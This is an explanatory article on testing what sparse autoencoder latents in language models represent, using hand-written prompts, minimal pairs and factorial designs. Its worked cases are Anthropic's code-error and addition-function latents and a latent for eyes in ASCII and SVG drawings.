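# Testing what a sparse autoencoder latent represents with hand-written prompts and minimal pairs

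## What a latent's label predicts and how a test prompt checks it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. The model's neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few units from a much larger dictionary. These units are called latents, or features in many papers, and researchers hope that each will respond to one kind of thing.

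Write $x$ for the model's activity at one token. The activation of latent $i$, the number that measures how strongly it responds there, is

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $W_i$ is a list of weights as long as $x$, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. So the activation is large when $x$ lies far along the direction $W_i$, and exactly zero when the weighted sum plus the constant comes out negative. A second formula puts the activity back together:

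$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes and $b^{dec}$ is another constant. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and penalises activation, which keeps most latents at zero on most tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 were active at any given token.

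This training doesn't attach words to a latent, so somebody has to label it afterwards, usually by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages with the highest activation and describing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts for each latent. For one latent, the examples were all about the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggests an obvious label. Language models now do much of this reading. In *SAGE* (2025), Han, Xu and colleagues have one model propose labels from high-activation text and another write new text to test them. The labels need testing because, as Templeton and colleagues warned about their own examples, high-activation text only suggests interpretations, and "more work needs to be done" to establish them.

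### Why the strongest texts cannot confirm the label

If a latent's top 20 texts all resembled "My dog sleeps by the door", the labels "dogs", "pets" and "the English word *dog*" would fit all 20, and "animals in a domestic scene" probably would too. Whoever proposes a label has already adjusted it to fit these texts, so it would fit them just as well if it were wrong.

A second problem is that a collection of texts on which a latent fired includes none on which it didn't, and reading more such texts doesn't fix this. Bricken and colleagues distinguish specificity (when the latent is on, the concept is usually present) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, the latent is usually on). Templeton and colleagues had the model Claude 3 Opus score roughly 1,000 activations per latent for their match with the label, which is good evidence about specificity but none about sensitivity. A latent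 can be specific and still miss instances of its concept. In a random sample of text, Bricken and colleagues found five examples of the prefix *al-*, the Arabic "the", on which their Arabic-script latent failed to fire and a different latent fired instead.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate them. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 activating excerpts without a label, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know where each text came from called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83%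 for genuine activating texts, so poor imitation probably does not explain most of the failures. Most latents in the sample responded reliably, but a person looking only at the activating texts of those 82 would have had no reason to doubt them.

It is therefore better to treat a label as a hypothesis about which inputs make the latent fire, including inputs that nobody has run yet. An input that the label covers is a positive test, where the latent should fire, and any other input is a negative test, where it should not. Firing on a negative test (unexpected firing) or failing to fire on a positive test (unexpected silence) counts against the label.

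### Five kinds of test input

The cases in later sections use five ways of writing such inputs. For the latent labelled "dogs" they look like this:

- A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one attribute and are otherwise alike: "My dog sleeps by the door" and "My cat sleeps by the door".
- A counterfactual rewrite starts from a text that already exists, preferably one that made the latent fire, and changes only the attribute that the label names: "We took the dog to the vet on Tuesday" becomes "We took the parrot to the vet on Tuesday".
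- A look-alike has the surface cues of the concept but lacks the concept: "She ate a hot dog at the match".
- A paraphrase test keeps the meaning and changes the wording: "The family hound naps beside the entrance".
- A translation test keeps the meaning and changes the language: "Mein Hund schläft an der Tür".

What makes these inputs useful is that rival labels disagree about them.

| Input | "dogs" | "the English word *dog*" | "pets" |
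|---|---|---|---|
| My dog sleeps by the door | fires | fires | fires |
| My cat sleeps by the door | silent | silent | fires |
| She ate a hot dog at the match | silent | fires | silent |
| The family hound naps beside the entrance | fires | silent | fires |
| Mein Hund schläft an der Tür | fires | silent | fires |

The top row is the kind of text the label was based on, and it can't distinguish the three candidates. The cat sentence distinguishes "pets" from the other two, and the hot dog sentence does the same for the word. Each of the three candidates predicts the same result for the paraphrase and the translation, but a fourth candidate, "dogs, in English text", would predict different results for them.

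Whether a latent should pass a paraphrase test depends on its label, so failing one is not in itself a defect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, gives the general rule that a control has to preserve whatever should not matter under the label. A latent for a grammatical contrast should still activate when the vocabulary changes, while a latent for a particular word need not. If a latent does not activate on the hound sentence, that refutes the label "dogs" and supports "the English word *dog*".

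When a latent doesn't fire on a test prompt, that is also weaker evidence about the model than about the latent. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, a known side effect of SAE training in which a general latent (say, for mathematics) doesn't fire on an input because a narrower one (for algebra) fires instead. The "dogs" latent might not fire on the hound sentence because the same SAE has a separate latent for hounds. The label would be wrong about the "dogs" latent, but the model could still have represented a dog.

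### Reading the result

An SAE gives a latent one activation per token, so the tester has to choose which token to measure. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, because these language models process text from left to right. In "The dog on the shelf was plastic", the word "plastic" comes too late to change the activation at "dog". A test of whether the latent distinguishes real dogs from toy ones therefore has to put the clue first ("The plastic dog...") or measure the activation at "plastic" or later.

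A common way to score an input is to take the latent's largest activation on any token. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, do this because it keeps the most salient response and depends less on the length of the text or on how often a cue recurs. However, the maximum doesn't record where the latent fired. A sentence gets the same score whether the latent fires on "dog" or equally strongly on "door", so it's worth keeping the activation for each token as well.

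The test also needs a threshold for firing, which researchers usually set relative to the latent's own range, since a value of 3 may be strong for one latent and faint for another. Ma and colleagues take the latent's highest activation over a set of texts already known to excite it. They count unexpected firing as a counterexample if the activation exceeds half of that maximum, and unexpected silence if it is below a tenth of that threshold, or 5% of the maximum. If the maximum is 8, the latent counts as firing above 4 and as silent below 0.4, and an activation in between is not a counterexample of either kind. The wide gap seems right because it makes it hard to discard a label over a borderline response.

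The threshold also determines which inputs the label has to explain, because lowering it enlarges the latent's firing set, the set of all inputs on which it responds above the threshold. At its strongest, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded almost only to the bridge, but at weaker levels it also responded to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. For the Arabic latent, Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of the tokens were Arabic script when the activation was above 5, but only 25% when the latent was barely active. A label that is correct at a high threshold can therefore be too narrow at a lower one. Bricken and colleagues argue that high activations matter more because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. They consider this argument strong for their one-layer model but partly conjecture for deeper ones.

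Edits can also mislead a tester by changing how the text is tokenized. Replacing "dog" with the name of a rare breed may turn one token into three, and "Dog" at the start of a sentence is often a different token from "dog" in the middle. The model's tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the Arabic latent typically fires only on the second. A tester who compared the same token position before and after an edit could conclude that the latent had stopped firing when its response had only moved by one token. To avoid such mistakes, testers can print the tokens after every edit, prefer replacements with the same number of tokens, and add a control edit that changes the token count but not the attribute.

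A latent may also fail to fire because the test prompt is too short. Tian and colleagues found that many latents stopped firing on their own activating texts when the researchers cut these texts to the ten tokens on either side of the response. They therefore kept only latents that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened excerpts. If a latent doesn't fire on a six-word test sentence, the tester should first check that a six-word sentence of a kind known to activate the latent makes it fire.

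### How a label can be wrong

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) worked out which tests can expose which errors in any hypothesis about which things have a property. They compare the cases that the hypothesis covers with the cases that have the property. Here, these are the inputs that the label covers and the firing set. For now, we ignore stray and wild dogs and treat every dog as a pet.

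| Relation | Label | Firing set | Positive test that exposes the error | Negative test that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label too narrow | dogs | pets | none exists | a cat sentence: fires |
| Label too broad | pets | dogs | a cat sentence: silent | none exists |
| Overlapping | dogs, wild ones included | pets | a wild-dog sentence: silent | a cat sentence: fires |
| Disjoint | dogs | cats | any dog sentence: silent | a cat sentence: fires |
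| Equal | dogs | dogs | none exists | none exists |

In the "too narrow" row, a tester can write sentences about spaniels, collies and terriers for a week, and every one of them will fire. In the "too broad" row the useless tests are the negative ones: sentences about tractors and tax returns leave the latent silent, just as the label "pets" predicts. The same cat sentence exposes both errors, as a negative test for the label "dogs" and as a positive test for the label "pets". Complete separation is unlikely in practice, because the label came from texts on which the latent fired. When the two sets coincide every test passes, but a pass can also occur in the other rows, so passes never prove a label. (The literature's terms are a hazard here. Klayman and Ha call it a false positive when the hypothesis predicts the property and the property is absent, which for a latent means unexpected silence.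 Ma and colleagues use the same term for unexpected firing.)

Klayman and Ha recommend testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which may fall inside or outside the label. However, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) found in *FALSIFYBENCH* that language models that mostly ran positive tests did worse when the rule was broader than their guess.

Positive tests even have a statistical advantage when the property is rare, which for a latent it nearly always is. Let $t$ be the share of all inputs on which the latent fires, and suppose that the label covers a share of the same size. Then the inputs that the label wrongly includes are exactly as numerous as those it wrongly leaves out. If $z^+$ is the chance that a randomly drawn positive test goes against the label, and $z^-$ the same chance for a negative test, this means $t\,z^+ = (1-t)\,z^-$, or

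$$z^+ = \frac{1-t}{t}\, z^-$$

Arabic script made up 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training tokens. If a label and the latent's firing set each covered that share of tokens, a random positive test would be about 770 times as likely to expose an error as a random negative test.

This result depends on two conditions, and labels for latents often don't meet the first. If the label is too narrow, positive tests cannot fail, and their advantage disappears. The second condition is that tests are drawn at random. Randomly drawn negative tests are mostly about unrelated things, such as tractors, and rarely include the cat sentence. But someone writing prompts by hand can choose cats, parrots, wolves and hot dogs, the inputs just outside the label's boundary, which the literature calls hard negatives. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*,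 report that close negatives, which they select by similarity, refute automatically written labels more effectively. They also find that such labels tend to be too broad, and catching that error takes varied positive tests as well. A label of "pets" needs tests with cats, parrots and goldfish, because twenty more with dogs would add little.

These tests check what activates a latent, not how it affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues treat claims about that effect separately and test them by changing the latent's activation and observing the model's predictions.

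### How much a passed test is worth

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label on three levels. The evidence is weak when only selected activating examples support the label, so every label read off the top 20 texts starts at this level. It is moderate when the label predicts the latent's activation on unseen positive and negative examples. The strongest grade requires tests with hard negatives and counterexamples, and a label that distinguishes the latent from similar ones. Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so a label with strong evidence on English prose could still have only weak evidence for German.

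A tester can easily overlook the last requirement because they normally look at one latent at a time. Bricken and colleagues found several latents that responded to Arabic and related scripts, including one that fired on the first token of a split character and another that fired on the last. The label "Arabic script" fits each of them but doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, "dogs" could pass every test in this section and still fit a dozen other latents in the same SAE, so the tester should also check how neighbouring latents respond to the same sentences and look for an input on which their activations differ.

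## A latent for errors in code: ruling out one explanation after another

Templeton and colleagues looked for complex latents in programming text, because whether code is correct is usually a matter of fact. They found latent 1M/1013764 in their smallest SAE and labelled it as representing errors in code. They reached this label by writing short prompts, most of which tested a simpler explanation that earlier results had not ruled out.

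### From a misspelled variable to "errors in code"

The opening prompt is a session in Python's interactive interpreter, where the user types a line and Python runs it immediately. The user defines a function `add(left, right)` that returns `left + rihgt`, then calls it with 1 and 2. No variable called `rihgt` exists, so the call fails. The latent fired almost continuously from the misspelled variable onwards. The correct lines before it are also Python, so "Python code" is a poor label. "Errors in Python", "typos", "typos in code" and "the letters *rihgt*" all fit.

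Templeton and colleagues then wrote the same bug in C and Scheme. The latent fired on both, although Scheme, which writes the sum as `(+ left rihgt)`, looks very little like Python. A latent for "errors in Python" should not have fired on these negative tests, so that label is too narrow. The label was worth testing because other latents in their SAEs responded to elements of Python syntax and carried over to some extent to Java, a related language, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

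Next, they moved the misspelling into ordinary English. When a user asks for help with walking directions that include "turn rihgt", the latent does not activate. It should activate on this message if it represents either typos or the letters *rihgt*, so the message is a positive test of both explanations, and both fail.

That left "typos in code". The latent fired on a negative test of this label, the expression `1 / 0`, which contains no typo. It also fired on a call with `n` set to -1 to `repeat(message, n)`, a function that prints a message `n` times.

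| Prompt | Rival label | Test of the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rihgt` in C and in Scheme | errors in Python | negative | fires |
| "turn rihgt" in an English message | typos; the letters *rihgt* | positive | silent |
| `1 / 0` | typos in code | negative | fires |
| `repeat("hello", -1)` | typos in code | negative | fires |

If we instead treat the same prompts as tests of the surviving label, "errors in code", only the English message is a negative test, and the other five are positive. Klayman and Ha's analysis implies that those five would all have given the same results if the latent responded to something broader than errors.

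The `repeat` prompt may be a sign of this. The function loops over `range(-1)`, which is empty, so it prints nothing and Python raises no error. Templeton and colleagues call the argument invalid, which is fair in the everyday sense, but on a strict reading of "errors" this is unexpected firing. Some of the texts from the SAE's dataset raise the same doubt. Many of the texts the latent fired on contain clear errors, such as adding a string to an integer or writing to a null pointer. But others contain programs that exit with a nonzero error code, which programmers often do on purpose, and one of the top texts has a loop that repeats until 0 equals 1, which is a way to write an infinite loop. Others contain names like `thisFunctionCrashes` and `hahahaICrash`, where the programmer evidently wanted the failure. "Code that is likely to fail or misbehave" might fit this collection better than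 "errors in code".

### A function that adds

Templeton and colleagues tested another latent, 1M/697189, with tighter control. It responds to the names of functions that add numbers. The latent fired on the function name `bar` when the code defined `bar` to add its two arguments, but not when the code defined it to multiply them. "Function names" and "the name *bar*" both predict that the latent would fire in the multiplying version, so this result refutes both explanations. However, only the adding version contains a plus sign, so "functions with a plus sign in the body" predicts these results as well as "functions that add" does.

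The next pair separates these two labels. Both programs define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies, followed by `bar`, whose body only calls one of the other two. The programs differ in a single letter, so they are a true minimal pair. The latent fired when `bar` called `foo` but did not fire when it called `goo`. In the first program, the body of `bar` has no plus sign, so this is a negative test that refutes "functions with a plus sign in the body". The second program has a plus sign before `bar`, so it is a positive test that refutes "functions defined after a plus sign".

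`bar(1, 2)` returns 3 in one program and 2 in the other, but the latent can't be responding to that difference, because it fires on the function's name, before the model has processed the arguments.

A rival that does survive is "functions that call *foo*", because `foo` is the adding function in both programs. Removing it would take two more programs, which the paper does not report, with the roles of `foo` and `goo` exchanged:

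| | `bar` calls `foo` | `bar` calls `goo` |
|---|---|---|
| `foo` adds, `goo` multiplies | fires (reported) | silent (reported) |
| `foo` multiplies, `goo` adds | should be silent | should fire |

This is a factorial design, in which the tester runs every combination of two or more attributes instead of changing them together. If the label is right, neither the row nor the column alone should determine whether the latent fires. It should fire only when the function that `bar` calls is the one that adds, whereas a latent for calls to `foo` would fire in the whole left column. The rival explanation, "functions that call *foo*", is not very plausible, but ruling it out takes only two extra prompts.

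Templeton and colleagues also set this latent to five times its maximum activation while the model evaluated `foo(1, 2)`, where `foo` multiplies its arguments. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returns a sum. This is evidence about the latent's effect on the output. The choice of arguments matters because adding 2 and 2 gives the same answer as multiplying them, so `foo(2, 2)` would not have shown the effect in the model's numerical answer.

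### What else changed in the English message

The English message is probably the weakest evidence in the argument about code errors. It keeps the misspelling and the nearby word "left", but it differs from the Python session in language, subject and format, and it contains no program that could fail. Templeton and colleagues wrote it as a message from a user to an assistant, in the chat format that Claude normally works with, which the SAE's training data did not include. Any of these differences could have kept the latent from activating.

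For rejecting "typos" this doesn't matter. That label covers every typo, in any format, so one clear silence counts against it whatever the cause. It matters for the conclusion that Templeton and colleagues drew next, that the latent has some specificity to code. To support that, a tester would want prompts that change one difference at a time:

- the buggy Python function pasted into a chat message, which keeps the error and changes the format
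- the walking directions as plain text, which removes the chat format and keeps the subject
- the misspelling in a comment beside correct code, as in `return left + right  # left plus rihgt`

The typo in a comment is the most useful of these tests. Python ignores everything after the `#` sign, so the code is still correct, and the setting is the same as in the original prompt. The latent should fire if it represents typos in a programming context, but not if it represents errors in code. None of these tests appears in the paper.

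### Crossing spelling with definition

The Python prompt has a similar problem, since the variable `rihgt` is both misspelled and undefined. The result for `1 / 0` shows that the latent responds to something besides typos, but it doesn't settle which attribute of `rihgt` made the latent fire. Perhaps the latent responds to anything that looks out of place in code, including harmless misspellings. A parameter named `rihgt` and used consistently is misspelled but perfectly valid, so spelling and definition can vary independently. Templeton and colleagues do not report such a test, but it needs only four prompts:

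| Prompt | Misspelled | Undefined | "typos in code" | "undefined names" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def add(left, right): return left + right` | no | no | silent | silent |
| `def add(left, rihgt): return left + rihgt` | yes | no | fires | silent |
| `def add(left, other): return left + right` | no | yes | silent | fires |
| `def add(left, right): return left + rihgt` | yes | yes | fires | fires |

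The bottom row is the original bug, on which the two labels agree. "Errors in code" and "undefined names" make the same predictions for all four prompts, because the only error in any of them is an undefined name. Templeton and colleagues distinguished those two explanations by finding that the latent fires on `1 / 0`, where every name is defined. Together with that result, the latent would support "errors in code" if it stayed inactive on the consistent `rihgt` and fired on the undefined `right`.

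Since activations are numbers, the tester can also measure how much each attribute contributes. Write $a_{su}$ for the activation, where $s$ is 1 if the name is misspelled and $u$ is 1 if it is undefined. The average effect of being undefined is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{01} + a_{11}) - (a_{00} + a_{10})\right]$$

and the average effect of the misspelling is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{10} + a_{11}) - (a_{00} + a_{01})\right]$$

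A third quantity, the interaction, measures whether one attribute changes the effect of the other:

$$I = (a_{11} - a_{10}) - (a_{01} - a_{00})$$

As an invented example, suppose the four activations, in the table's order, are 0, 1, 6 and 7. Then $U = 6$, $S = 1$ and $I = 0$, so the latent responds almost entirely to the undefined name. If the activations are instead 0, 0, 0 and 7, then $U$ and $S$ are both 3.5 and $I$ is 7. Here the latent responds only when both attributes are present, so the equal values of $U$ and $S$ don't mean that it responds to each attribute separately. A tester who ran only the original bug would see 7 in both cases.

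Two details could spoil this test. When `rihgt` first appears in the parameter list, the model has no evidence of whether the programmer will use the same spelling later, so the relevant activation is the one in the function's body. But a response to the parameter list might carry over into the body, since the latent stayed on for so long after the original bug.

The other problem is that the final name has occurred before in the two valid functions but not in the two faulty ones. A latent for new names in a function's body would therefore produce the same pattern as a latent for undefined names. Adding the comment `# add left and right` above the third function solves this for the correctly spelled case, because "right" has then occurred before but is still undefined.

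### Is an error message about to appear?

The buggy prompts also all end just before the computer's reply. The Python and Scheme prompts are interactive sessions, and the C prompt shows a programmer printing a file and then compiling it. For `rihgt` and `1 / 0`, the reply would be an error message, which would be unlikely after a question about walking directions. The label "an error message is about to appear" therefore predicts every result except possibly the one for `repeat("hello", -1)`, after which Python prints nothing. Even that result is weak evidence against the label, since the model may have wrongly predicted an error.

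Testing this rival takes another factorial design, which again goes beyond what Templeton and colleagues report. It crosses whether the code contains a mistake with whether an error message follows:

| | Error message follows | No error message |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | `add(1, 2)`, with `left + rihgt` in the body | `add(1, 2)`, with `left - right` in the body |
| No mistake | `raise StopIteration`, typed on purpose | `add(1, 2)`, with `left + right` in the body |

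A function called `add` that subtracts is wrong, but Python will run it and print -1 without an error message. Typing `raise StopIteration` makes Python stop with an error message, but that is what the user wanted. Most other Python exceptions have "Error" in their names, which the latent could easily pick up on. The "errors in code" explanation predicts that the latent will fire along the top row, while the rival explanation predicts that it will fire down the left column.

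It would also help to measure the probability that the model gives to "Traceback" as the next word, since Python's error messages normally begin with it. If that probability is close to zero after the `repeat` call and the latent still fires, that would count against the rival explanation. The steering experiments don't help much here, because when Templeton and colleagues forced the latent on, the model produced a false error message for correct code, which would be expected under either label.

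### How many prompts, and which errors?

In a footnote, Templeton and colleagues say that they have not established that the latent represents all forms of code error, and that they suspect many latents represent different kinds. If so, "errors in code" is also too broad, and prompts containing kinds of error they haven't tried could show this. The errors they wrote into their prompts are fairly conspicuous. A missing colon, a loop that stops one step early and the `add` function that subtracts would be natural additions.

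The same SAE also has a latent for security vulnerabilities, 1M/570621. Some code fits both labels, such as C code that copies a string into a buffer one byte too small. Recording both latents' activations on such code, and on errors that pose no security risk, would help test whether the labels distinguish the two latents.

There is also the matter of numbers. Templeton and colleagues mention testing several examples of English typos, but they print one. A single silence is enough to refute a label that covers every typo, but it says little about how often the latent fires on typos in general. If a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from some population and the latent is silent on all of them, the highest firing rate that is still compatible with this result at the 95% confidence level is

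$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For one prompt this is 95%, for ten it is 26%, and for thirty about 10%.

The formula requires random draws, and hand-picked prompts are not random. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which deals with neurons, proposes a way to generate random prompts for code. The tester lists the factors that surround the construct being tested, such as names, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs, and measures how often each value occurs in a reference collection of code. A program then draws prompts at those rates and logs every draw. One set keeps the construct in its normal role, while a control set puts the same token inside a string, a comment or part of a longer name. Any response to the control set must come from the token alone. The comment containing `rihgt` is a hand-written control of the same kind. Random draws also work well with a factorial design. The tester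 fixes the two attributes being crossed and draws everything else at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular function that adds two numbers.

A large number of inputs does not make up for missing controls, though. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for latents that predict whether Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, will write correct code. They measured activations on 1,000 Python problems at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their best error-predicting latent flagged 98.5% of the problems the model went on to get wrong, and the model got 70.3% of the flagged problems wrong. A latent that flagged every problem would do about as well if 70% of the solutions were wrong. The latent scored only about 0.6 on a measure of how well its activations rank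 wrong solutions above right ones, where chance is 0.5.

It is also unclear what this latent represents. It fires before any code is written, so it can't be responding to an error in the code, and it may just respond to hard problems. Tahimic and Cheng say it detects anomalies such as null values and also responds to foreign-language tokens. But they base this on the words the latent makes more likely in the output, not on the inputs that activate it.

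### The objection to naming latents after their strongest examples

AIZI (2024) objected more generally, in the LessWrong forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, that a latent is not the same thing as its strongest examples and that naming it after them creates a false sense of security. AIZI compared such names to calling water "the drowning liquid". The main case was the Golden Gate Bridge latent, whose typical activating text was irrelevant to the bridge by Templeton and colleagues' own scores.

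Someone might want to shut an AI system down whenever the code-error latent fires too much. AIZI objected that the latent fires on many things that aren't code errors, so this alarm would go off too often, and that a higher threshold would miss real errors. The objection is plausible but unsettled, because AIZI gave no figures for it, and Templeton and colleagues reported their scores for four simpler latents but not for this one.

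One of AIZI's co-authors replied under the post. The reply accepts that nobody should interpret a latent by its maximum alone, but argues, as Bricken and colleagues did, that strong activations matter more because of their effect on the model's predictions. It proposes weighting each response by its strength. For a set $C$ of tokens where the concept is present, and $f(t)$ for the activation at token $t$, the weighted share is

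$$\frac{\sum_{t \in C} f(t)}{\sum_{t} f(t)}$$

A latent might fire on 100 tokens, with an activation of 10 at each of 10 real errors and 1 at each of 90 other places. Only 10% of the tokens it fires on are errors, but weighted by activation, the share is 100 out of 190, or 53%.

The reply also concedes a good deal, because if the latent marks code errors only at its strongest and has other functions at lower levels, switching it off would disrupt those functions too. AIZI suggested in return that hiding activations below about half of a latent's maximum might help, and connected this to the post's open question of how often any latent is that strong. The weighting seems reasonable for someone who wants to know what the latent mostly contributes to the model. It is much less useful for someone who wants an alarm, since 90 of the 100 alarms in the example would still be false unless the threshold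 were higher.

Hand-written prompts avoid part of this problem if the tester records how strongly the latent responds to each one, because the tester chooses them without regard to that strength. Templeton and colleagues show their results as highlighted text and don't say what fraction of the maximum each response reached, so a reader can't tell whether `1 / 0` activates the latent strongly or weakly.

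The objection is older than SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT. In one dataset, the sentences that activated it most strongly suggested song titles, but in a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. The paper therefore recommends using several datasets. A label can also fail to match a latent's effect on the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a latent whose top texts suggested an AI disclaiming thoughts and feelings, but whose effect on the model's answers contradicted that label.

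A few well-chosen look-alikes can be enough to expose such labels. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and public SAEs to repeat parts of the work on Claude. A language model had written the labels for these SAEs from activating text. A latent labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences failed on a sentence about a photographer's camera settings.

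Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee-related latents from a single layer. For each latent, they wrote ten terms that closely fitted its label, then measured all five latents on every list. After rescaling, the matching latent responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. They chose their examples to illustrate problems and say these are not representative, so the results don't show how common bad labels are. They also found labels that their tests supported, including one for expressions of regret and sadness.

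Tests with typed-in text can also mislead in the other direction. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five doctoral students a tool that by default shows the texts that activate a latent most strongly, and also lets users enter their own. Some students found latents whose behaviour they could not easily reproduce with test cases. One possible reason is that the tool displays only a few words around the token with the highest activation, so a user who copies just those words leaves out context that the latent may need. Tian and colleagues had the same problem with shortened excerpts.

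## A latent for eyes in text drawings: deleting, moving and recolouring parts

What a character represents in a text drawing depends on the characters around it. The character "@" usually belongs to an email address, but in a face made of keyboard characters (ASCII art) it can be an eye. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) describes a latent in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that fires on such eyes, on eyes in SVG code, and on prose about eyes in several languages.

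SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format for drawings. A web browser turns the code into a picture, but in these experiments the language model gets only the code. A very simple face could look like this:

```
<svg width="200" height="200">
  <circle cx="100" cy="100" r="80" fill="gold"/>
  <circle cx="70" cy="80" r="9"/>
  <circle cx="130" cy="80" r="9"/>
</svg>
```

`cx` and `cy` are the coordinates of a circle's centre, and `r` is its radius. The first circle is the head and the other two are eyes, which a reader can tell only from their sizes and positions.

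Anthropic published the work in a collection of short updates and asked readers to treat it like something a colleague shares "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". Tarng and colleagues show highlighted drawings and code but report no activations, thresholds or firing rates, so each result is an example of what a latent did on one drawing.

### Taking the words out first

Tarng and colleagues generated the faces with Claude and then removed every comment or description, including any that could identify a part or the whole face. A latent that fires on prose about eyes should also fire on a comment like `<!-- left eye -->`, which would not show whether it responds to drawn eyes. Such words are common in SVG code. *Chat2SVG* (2024), a drawing system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has the model give each shape an ID and explain it in a comment. People also name parts in their code, as in Algonquin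 Design's web-design tutorial *SVG smiley face*, where the eyes have the class names `left-eye` and `right-eye`.

Comments are easy to delete, and so are the `title` and `desc` elements, which the *Rendering Model* chapter of W3C's SVG standard lists among those that never appear in the picture. Class names need more care because the tutorial uses the class `face` to colour the head gold. Deleting that name would turn the head black and hide the black eyes. It's safer to replace each name with a neutral one, such as `c1`, in both the shape and the colour rule.

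Some evidence suggests that names like these affect what a model gets from the code. In *mEOL*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) had a model simplify SVG files and add names such as `id="bird"` without changing the picture. They then searched 1,426 drawings by text description, using only the code. With the rewritten files, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked the right drawing first 17% of the time, against about 1% for older methods on the original files. The new names explain only part of this gain, since they also changed the prompts and the structure of the code.

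### How much of a face is enough?

The first edits were meant to find the least context that activates the latent. An "@" by itself did not activate it. In ASCII art, an underscore for the top of the head, a forehead with slashes and two "@" signs were enough. In SVG, the latent activated on the eyes when only a circle for the face came before them. It did not activate without this context, which rules out two simple labels, "the character @" and "small circles in SVG".

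These edits don't show whether the first circle has to be a face or just a large circle. Tarng and colleagues write that a circle activates "eye" latents only inside a larger structure that activates "face" latents, but a latent for small circles that follow a large one would give the same results. Changing one number would distinguish the two. If the canvas in the example is 600 units wide, changing the first `cx` from 100 to 400 would put the head to the right of the two dots instead of around them, while keeping the shapes and their order the same. The latent should then stop firing if it represents eyes in a face, but keep firing if it represents small circles after a large one.

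Look-alikes are harder to write here because a face and a button with two holes can have identical code. A button with four holes would work better, as long as the tester measures the activation at the last hole.

Next, Tarng and colleagues gave the model a full face, with yellow fill in the SVG version, but moved the eyes above it in the text. The latent no longer fired, which they take to show how important the framing context is. But later tokens can't affect an activation, so the face below the eyes makes no difference to how the latent responds to them. The edit therefore repeats the earlier test of eyes without a face.

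Moving the eyes can also change the picture. W3C specifies that SVG shapes cover the ones that come earlier in the code, so a yellow head placed after the eyes will hide them. This can't explain why the latent didn't fire, since the yellow circle had not yet appeared in the text, but someone judging the test by the finished picture might decide that the latent was right not to fire. Drawing the head as an outline, with `fill="none"`, keeps the eyes visible in either order. ASCII art has no equivalent solution, because moving characters earlier in the text also moves them up or left in the picture.

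### Colour, radius and size

Tarng and colleagues describe their latents as sensitive to surface details in one passage and resilient to them in another, but the two passages mostly concern different models and drawings. "Base" here means Sonnet 4.5 before it was trained as an assistant.

| Edit | Model | Drawing | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters in each line | Haiku 3.5 | ASCII face | affects the activation |
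| Colour of the circles | Haiku 3.5 | SVG face | affects the activation |
| Width and height of the image | Haiku 3.5 | SVG face | affects the activation |
| Colour or radius of parts | Sonnet 4.5 base | SVG dog | little effect |

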